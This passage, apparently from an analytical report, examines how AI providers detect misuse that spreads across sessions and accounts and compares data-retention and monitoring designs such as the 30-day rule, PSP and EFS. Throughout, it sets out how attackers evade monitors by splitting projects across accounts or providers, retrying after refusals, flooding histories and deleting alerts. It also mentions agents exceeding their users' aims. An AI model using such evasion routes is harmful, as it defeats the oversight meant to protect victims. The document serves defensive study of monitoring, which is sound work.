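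Most of the improvement came simply from combining the sessions. If half of the simulated users were attackers, the checklist caught only about five more attacks than the 20-message monitor. The checklist was also less affected by one kind of tampering, in which the researchers flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. Its recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message monitor's fell from 59% to 43%.

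The checklist also wrongly flagged more harmless users, which the last column does not show. On the same assumption, it flagged about 6 of 168 (3.6%), compared with about 3 (1.8%) for the session-by-session monitor. A service with millions of users could not act on 3.6% of them. Some of those flags may have fallen on the failed attacks, which would make them less of a mistake.

A checklist also works only for attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. The test covered two kinds of harm, and each attacker used one account and did not try to evade the monitor. The results are good evidence that sessions reveal more when reviewed together, but weak evidence about what a determined person could do.

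### Whether one step gives the project away

A defender of ordinary classifiers can reply that a harmful project rarely consists entirely of innocent steps. At some point the user has to ask for something that few honest people want, and a long project gives the classifier many chances to detect misuse. If each of 40 exchanges had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the classifier would flag at least one exchange in 87% of projects.

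The experiments partly support this. Isak and Dressman's session-by-session monitor still caught 44.6% of attacks that were designed to look harmless in every session. The figure might be higher in biology, where Anthropic's classifiers covered much of the neighbouring material. The history gap is therefore narrower than one would expect from the argument alone, and a better classifier can narrow it further by recognising fainter traces.

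But after a classifier refuses a request, a misuser can still continue by rephrasing the question, looking up that one step in a textbook or asking a freely available model. A real-time classifier that keeps no record assesses the next request without reference to the refusal, whereas a monitor with a history can count the refusals and detect that they all concern the same project. The reply is also weaker for cyberattacks, in which the decisive step may be identical to a security tester's daily work, and it hardly applies to the forty job applications.

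### Honest users with suspicious histories

A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may have risk scores shifted up as much as a misuser's. In the risk-score example, if both shifts are 0.3, averaging has a 75% probability of flagging either user after 100 exchanges. Longer histories reduce errors caused by chance, but they make this false positive more likely.

Even without such specialists, most flags would be wrong because misusers are so rare. As in other asynchronous monitoring, a second check would have to separate the correct flags from the false ones.

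Even a complete history sometimes doesn't show whether a user intends harm. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Together, the questions look damning now that we know what he did, but a sport shooter planning a holiday weekend could have asked all three.

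A provider can reduce these errors by using what it knows about the user. It can compare a verified toxicologist with other toxicologists, and a vetted tester's activity with the work described on the application. The most useful sign may be a change in behavior. If the electricity company's tester began probing a former employer's systems, that would stand out against months of ordinary work. These comparisons also make a toxicologist who really is planning a poisoning harder to detect, but they leave the provider with far fewer people to investigate.

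An honest user who is wrongly flagged loses some privacy if a reviewer reads a few of their conversations, but may lose their work if their account is closed. The case for reviewing a flag before acting on it is therefore stronger when the evidence is weaker.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

A misuser who knows that the provider keeps a history for each account can use several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to catch such people without knowing who owned which account. A standard monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then groups the request with similar ones from all users. When a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together to check whether they belong to one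 attack.

In a test, the researchers divided hard cybersecurity tasks among separate accounts and hid them in a large volume of harmless traffic. A weaker model that could solve none of the tasks alone solved 37 to 40% of them by directing stronger models without revealing the overall aim to them.

When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the best standard monitor caught 55%, with each wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. At 10 to 1, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% and the standard monitor caught 75%, at roughly similar false-positive rates. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

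This is an improvement under difficult conditions, but the monitor isn't ready for a public service. Its false-positive rate is nearly thirty times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its newest real-time classifiers. Harmful conversations are also much rarer than one in a hundred in real traffic, and the monitor's advantage narrowed in testing as harmless traffic grew. The test counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any request in it, but a real attacker might have carried on after a refusal.

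Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They found ways to disguise related requests so that the monitor put them in different groups, and the researchers revised the design. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak try similar variants of it from several accounts. Linking accounts may therefore help a provider find jailbreaks sooner, as well as find people who spread a project across many requests.

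Brown and colleagues present the 2025 espionage campaign as a case in which Anthropic joined evidence from separate sessions. That description fits the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the campaign and banning accounts, but Anthropic attributes the first detection only to the attack's persistence. The campaign shows that investigators can connect accounts once they know what to look for, but it is weaker evidence that an automatic monitor could have connected them from the start.

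### When nothing connects the accounts

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a program. They could belong to three students who each need one part, or to one person who combines all three. The provider receives the same requests either way. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no monitor can tell the two cases apart using only the requests and whatever account information the provider can observe. A more capable model doesn't help, because the provider still can't observe what happens to the answers afterwards.

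The monitor can still stop the attack by refusing one of the necessary parts, but then it refuses honest people who want that part too. Sun and colleagues calculate the best result that an ideal monitor could achieve if attackers try only once and both they and honest users arrive through fresh accounts:

lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*

Here *B* is the average number of honest requests that the monitor refuses, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. Suppose the least popular part of the program attracts nine honest requests for each attacker's request. Refusing all nine along with the attacker's request stops the attack. A monitor that refuses at random half the time refuses 4.5 honest requests on average and lets half the attacks succeed.

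Safeguards that block only some attempts offer almost no protection against an attacker who can retry. Each refusal helps the attacker find an approach that works, but doesn't reveal whether the refused user was an attacker.

The experiments closely match the theory. Sun and colleagues used 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do in full, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts of those tasks. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. When the kinds of task were new to the monitors and many honest users wanted the same parts, every monitor within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them succeed after one retry. When few honest users wanted those parts, the best monitor within the limits let about 40% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 84% after five attempts.

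One comparison shows why a monitor's record must link requests to whoever is combining the answers. Researchers gave a monitor perfect information about which part each request was for. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack but refused about 22% of the harmless requests for the same parts. With a separate record for each account, it refused no honest users but failed to stop any attacker who used fresh accounts. A hypothetical monitor given the identity of whoever was combining the answers would have stopped every attack without refusing anyone else.

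These limits assume that the provider can't connect the accounts and that the attacker can get new ones without effort. In practice, a phone number, payment card or identity check adds a little time or risk to opening an account, and an attacker who needs a hundred accounts has to go through this a hundred times. If honest users also keep stable accounts, newcomers stand out. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues examined, an ideal monitor could stop every first attempt while refusing only 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same parts. Retries weakened this too, and attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. So the provider also has to make retries harder, for example by limiting how many requests a new account can make.

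Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device, login credentials or network address, which are harder to replace than a user name. But each of these can also link accounts that belong to different people. Thousands of students at a university may share one network address, and their combined requests will include the parts of almost any project. If the provider treats them as one user, its monitor will mistake unrelated requests for steps in a single project.

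Misusers don't always hide the links between their accounts. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt to copy its model, and investigators traced the espionage group's accounts from one to another. A careful attacker could hide these links better and also divide the work between several companies, so that none of them had the whole history. Linking accounts is therefore most likely to catch people who need to make many requests or who repeat themselves, and least likely to catch a patient individual who makes few requests and uses a new identity for each.

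Any of these checks needs some record of earlier exchanges. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that effective detection means storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. In principle, a provider could keep much less than the full text, such as a list of risk scores for averaging or a record of which checklist items were met. But if investigators later discover a kind of misuse that nobody had scored, they need the conversations themselves to search for earlier cases.

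## Keeping the history: data retention, privacy and who reviews alerts

Some business customers have a contract for *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the AI provider discards each prompt and answer after processing the request, so it has no history to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic approve these customers individually, and neither offers ZDR on its consumer plans. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, but ZDR excludes the customer's content from them.

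A provider can still run real-time classifiers on requests from a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer. When an employee of a law firm sends a fifth message in a chat, for example, the firm's software sends the four earlier messages with it, so the classifier can assess the whole conversation. The provider discards everything after sending the answer, so the employee's next chat starts with no history and the later layers have no text to analyze.

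Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* set a limit of two years for content flagged as a violation. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. A provider could in principle use stored classifier results to build a crude history of a ZDR customer, but nobody could read the exchanges behind a suspicious pattern to check it.

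### Why companies ask for it

In 2026, more than 100 customers told Anthropic why data retention and human review concern them. A company that lets another vendor store its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and follow its internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive data. Many companies also hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and non-public financial information. If a law firm uses a model to review a planned merger and the conversation is flagged, a reviewer at the AI company who reads it learns of the merger.

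OpenAI must approve a customer for ZDR or a similar control called Modified Abuse Monitoring before storing the customer's data in Japan, Canada or most other places outside the United States. Many foreign customers therefore have reduced logging even if they mainly cared about where their data is stored.

The law doesn't always require deletion. Anthropic used to require zero data retention (ZDR) from customers who needed its API to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. It now offers them an arrangement in which it may store patient data, protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs. OpenAI also lets customers with a healthcare agreement process patient data under some of its retention options. For a hospital, the legal question is often who can access the data and how well it's protected. A bank or law firm may have promised its clients more than the law requires, and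 it can't easily renegotiate thousands of contracts when a new model comes out.

### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days for every model it designates as "covered". These are the Mythos class and future models with similar abilities. Fable 5 is covered because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The rule affected only organisations that had ZDR, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

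Anthropic justified the rule by citing espionage, data extortion and attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. This last tactic is obvious only to someone who can compare the prompts.

The company also bars employees from reading the stored text by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and every access goes into a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

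A bank with ZDR could turn on retention in one workspace, use Fable 5 there for tasks without sensitive data, and keep ZDR and the older models everywhere else. The API returned an error for Fable 5 requests from a ZDR workspace. Anthropic said that customers generally understood the safety reasons for the retention rule, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under it.

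OpenAI responded to the same complaint on 19 August by previewing a system called *Private Safety Processing* (PSP). Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent models required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR while looking for misuse across related requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper in September.

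On 1 September, Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), in which customers store the data themselves. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a retreat after customers pushed back. Competition may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had probably started the work before OpenAI's preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose membership includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months designing EFS with Anthropic.

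EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR in the meantime. The public beta opened in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

OpenAI's system has also moved beyond the preview. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed PSP among its data controls, with setup requirements for customers, and cited the technical white paper. The documentation doesn't show whether OpenAI met its September date for either the system or the paper.

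### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose a company's AI agents probe another firm's network for ten days, and each request looks like ordinary security research. Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI's real-time classifiers still check every exchange, and the text then stays in storage that the company controls. An automated system reads related exchanges together and may recognise the ten days of probing as one attack.

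The system then sends two messages. The company gets a full alert, which it can investigate in its own records. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high", which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff never receive the text, even when the system has flagged it. If the company thinks the alert is wrong, it can appeal and choose to share evidence.

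In the August preview, OpenAI also described an option in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The November documentation lists a similar arrangement called Private Retention with PSP, in which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its infrastructure and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. It also says that OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. A sample is enough to detect an agent that makes thousands of suspicious requests, but it is much less useful against someone who makes 40 harmless-looking ones, because it may include only a few of them and the rest may not be flagged.

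OpenAI's promise to keep offering ZDR is also conditional. The company reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after notifying them in writing, and move them to Private Retention. If it reasonably considers it necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose "Safety Retention", which lets its staff read conversations that its classifiers have flagged. For a customer under serious suspicion, OpenAI can therefore do much the same as Anthropic's 30-day rule allows, but only from the date of the notice, which also warns the customer.

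### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

With EFS, the same company stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account at Amazon or Google, or at Microsoft once Anthropic adds support. The company sets the access rules, keeps the audit log and can encrypt everything with its own keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

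Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs that someone is using stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. If the systems detect a pattern, they create a "Safety Case". The company's security team can fetch it from cloud storage or through an API, and can import it into their existing software for tracking security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in the company's own store.

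The company's own staff decide what to do next. In its published guidance, Anthropic already advises businesses that build on its API to set up human review of flagged prompts and to restrict or remove users who often break the rules. Because EFS can connect requests from different days, it gives these businesses a much better source of alerts. The announcement describes no signal that also goes to Anthropic, which is the clearest difference from OpenAI's design.

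Customers can separately turn on their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review, so a company could store the data itself and still allow Anthropic's reviewers to read flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and transfers. These options also slightly limit what customers can do. According to the current version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the API rejects large batch jobs under EFS, and customers who use their own encryption keys can't get answers from the covered models in a guaranteed data format.

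On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic therefore depends on the cloud company to operate the monitor and on the customer to act on what the monitor detects.

### What each design lets the provider do

The table compares the arrangements as the two companies describe them. The EFS column applies to customers that have turned on their own storage and fully automated review.

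| | ZDR alone | Anthropic's 30-day rule | ZDR with PSP (OpenAI) | EFS (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Nobody at the provider | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer | The customer |
| Time window | One request | 30 days, longer for flagged content | Not stated in the August preview | A rolling window; length not stated in the announcement |
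| View across accounts | None | Across customers, where Anthropic holds the data | Across related requests; no method described for comparing customers | Across one customer's sessions and accounts; no method described for comparing customers |
| Who reviews flagged text | Nobody, apart from exceptions | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff receive | Results for single requests | The flagged text | Category and severity | No signal described |
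| Who can act on a pattern | Nobody, because nobody sees it | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

Under every arrangement, the real-time classifiers still block what they detect, and both providers can close an account that breaks their rules. The arrangements differ in what a provider can learn from several requests that each get past the classifiers.

The row on accounts deserves more attention than either announcement gives it. One customer can be a platform with a hundred thousand users of its own. A monitor that reads the platform's store could link ten accounts that one fraudster has opened there. If the fraudster opens five accounts on that platform and five on a competing one, the evidence is split between two stores with different owners. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built for distributed attacks groups similar requests from all users, which it couldn't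 do if each customer's requests had to be kept separate. The companies could let the monitor export a compact description of each suspicious request for comparison, but that description would contain information about the customer's work.

### A project longer than the window

A 30-day window is long enough to reveal most of the misuse that companies have reported. The Iranian influence operation that OpenAI stopped in October had been publishing for more than a year, but its operators did much the same thing every month, so any 30 days would have shown them placing articles under the names of invented journalists. Any 30 days would also reveal a fraudster who keeps applying for jobs under new names.

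A project that builds up gradually is harder to detect. Suppose someone asks one mildly suspicious question a day for 100 days, with the same weak risk signal as in the earlier averaging example. With all 100 scores, the monitor would have a 75% chance of flagging this person. A 30-day window contains only 30 scores, and the chance of a flag on any one day falls to about 25%. The monitor can check again as the window moves, but repeated checks would also flag more honest users by mistake, so the provider would have to raise the threshold.

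The provider could restore the average by keeping each conversation's risk score for a year after deleting the text, though this wouldn't help with kinds of misuse that nobody had scored.

Customer-held storage could give the monitor a longer history than Anthropic's own rule does. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, and a bank may well keep business records for years. But if the monitor reads only the last 30 days, older records are useful only to the bank's own investigators.

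### A customer that receives its own alerts

Suppose five people set up a company, get ZDR with EFS and use the model to write tools for extortion. The monitor creates a Safety Case, which goes to the company's security team, who are the people writing the tools. They learn that their method is detectable, and they can change it and see whether another Safety Case appears. This kind of feedback is useful to attackers, who defeated Anthropic's self-assessment more than half the time when they could see which attempts failed.

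Access control is the main protection here. Anthropic checks an organisation's eligibility before admitting it to EFS, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. A large bank is very unlikely to be a front for extortionists, but the check has to keep out every bad customer at the start because the provider no longer receives reports from the later layer. It also has to be strict enough for resellers and platforms, which might tolerate misuse by users who pay well.

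Negligent customers are probably more common than malicious ones. A small firm might turn on EFS because a client demanded it, then leave the Safety Cases unread. If the API customer behind more than 100,000 child-abuse violations had held the only copy of the text, Anthropic would have had little evidence to pass on.

OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI also learns that something is wrong. But it then has to decide how to treat the customer from only a category and a severity level, and a real security-testing firm will produce the same signal as an extortion gang. Suspending everyone with a severe alert will interrupt honest testers, while asking for an explanation first gives the gang time and lets it hand over a harmless selection of its records. OpenAI could require a complete record before it lifts a suspension, but under the preview, the customer decides what to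 share.

A rule for escalating neglected cases would improve EFS. For example, if a customer hadn't closed a severe Safety Case within two days, the monitor could send Anthropic the case's category but none of the customer's text.

Customers also control the storage, so a dishonest one could delete records or cut off the monitor's access. Anthropic can require a working monitoring setup as a condition of using the model, as it already does when it rejects requests from workspaces without the required retention. That stops a customer who switches the monitor off, but is less certain to stop one who deletes a few conversations every night.

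### Work divided among providers

Neither these designs nor longer retention helps much against someone who splits a project among OpenAI's model, Anthropic's model and an open-weight model run at home.

AI companies could in theory share information about suspicious activity. If Anthropic's reviewers have read a suspicious conversation under the 30-day rule, they can describe the method and the target to reviewers at OpenAI, who can search their own records for the same target. A signal that contains only a category and severity can't support such a search, since thousands of unrelated customers could produce "cyberattack, high" in the same week. When customers review their own alerts, the people who know the details have no access to either provider's records and may have no reason to contact the providers. Large banks already exchange information about threats, so they could partly replace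 the providers here, but a three-person start-up could not.

### A thief with a customer's credentials

Customer-run review works best when the customer is the victim. If someone in another country uses a bank employee's access key at three in the morning to scan foreign networks, the bank can ask the employee and cancel the key within minutes. A reviewer at Anthropic would know much less about what that employee normally does. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and ordinary ZDR leaves no record of earlier behaviour for comparison.

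The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen AI key for three weeks. Throughout that time, a monitor with a 30-day window would have covered both the owner's earlier activity and the thieves', so an attentive security team could have stopped them far sooner.

The weakness appears when the thief has more than the AI key, as when the same criminals took over another victim's cloud systems. If that victim had used EFS and kept its records and Safety Cases in the same cloud account, the intruders could have read and deleted the alerts about themselves and taken the stored conversations. Keeping the records in a separate account with separate administrators reduces this danger. Under OpenAI's design, the intruders could delete the victim's copy of an alert but not the signal already sent to OpenAI. Anthropic's 30-day rule also keeps the text of the conversations out of their reach, unless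 the retained data stays in the victim's cloud.

### The case for keeping less

Companies that want ZDR are usually open to monitoring. Anthropic found that businesses have long monitored their own staff for insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents, but objected to an outside company storing the data and to outsiders reading it. Scott DePasquale, who leads the banks' resilience centre, said its members wanted to know who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

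OpenAI adds that financial records, health data and unpublished research are regulated and are essential to its customers' competitive position. Keeping prompts also creates a security risk. A thief or a dishonest employee could take any additional copy of a bank's prompts, and an AI company that stored such copies for thousands of businesses would be an attractive target.

This argument supports ordinary ZDR more strongly than the new systems. Under ordinary ZDR, a company that keeps no logs of its own has no stored conversations that anyone could steal or demand in court. Under EFS, that company must start storing them. "Zero data retention" now means that the provider retains nothing, while the customer may store more sensitive text than before. This makes little difference to a bank that already records its employees' communications, but a small company that chose ZDR because it couldn't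 protect a large archive may be worse off.

### The case for keeping more

Anthropic argues for retaining data because some attacks spread over many requests. According to Pogorelec, its September report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations where one AI agent passed tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. EFS and PSP address this part of the argument, provided that their monitors work as well on data stored by a customer as they would on data stored by Anthropic or OpenAI.

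They don't address the part about human investigators. If the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had worked through a customer with EFS, Anthropic's staff could not have read the records to trace other accounts and warn the victims. The customer might not have wanted to warn anyone either. For example, a company that discovers its own employee has attacked a competitor has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

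Restricting access to the text also slows down improvements to the safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners use EFS data to train models or classifiers. If a new jailbreak first appears among EFS customers, Anthropic can't train on those examples unless a customer volunteers them. It will have to train its safeguards mainly on data from consumers and from customers who accepted retention, and attackers in those groups may behave differently from someone inside a bank.

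How much misuse depends on these differences is unclear. Anthropic's announcement cites "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in recent months, including thefts of business customers' credentials, but doesn't give a count or indicate how much of this misuse single-request classifiers had missed. Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 for nearly three months while it finished EFS, which suggests that it considered the risk from vetted businesses tolerable. Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, and both could be true.

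A strict retention rule seems hardest to justify for large regulated companies with good security teams, which are unlikely to be malicious and are well placed to deal with a thief. It is easier to justify for new or lightly vetted customers, because a customer's own review offers little protection if that customer is the one misusing the model. Both providers' eligibility checks already make this distinction to some extent.

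### Proving that nobody looks and that the monitor works

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in August that the dispute was more about how much raw text a company needs besides its alerts than about privacy versus monitoring. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia said Anthropic wants enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Eight days later, Anthropic announced a system that lets the customer hold both the case and the alert.

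Gogia also thought such systems were entirely feasible and that the difficulty was verifying them. The customer's encryption keys protect stored text, but the model needs readable text to answer a question, and the monitor needs it to judge the question. While they process that text, the customer has to trust that the provider's software does only what the provider has promised.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, proposes in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that customers get technical guarantees they can audit instead of only promises. *Confidential computing* processes data in a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't inspect. *Remote attestation* gives the customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. With both, a bank could verify that only the agreed monitor had read its text, without relying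 on anyone at the provider to vouch for it.

Attestation can't show how well the monitor works. A bank could confirm that the right program had run and still not know whether it catches half of all attacks or nearly all of them. Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false-positive rate. The provider is also less able to find out, because its staff can't read the conversations that the monitor passed. It could run test accounts with a known harmful project through a willing customer's system and count how many produce an alert.

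Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and incidents. When someone finds a new jailbreak, providers need to change their monitors within days. A customer who checks every new version before it processes any confidential text will get the fix later, while one who accepts updates automatically again has to trust the provider.
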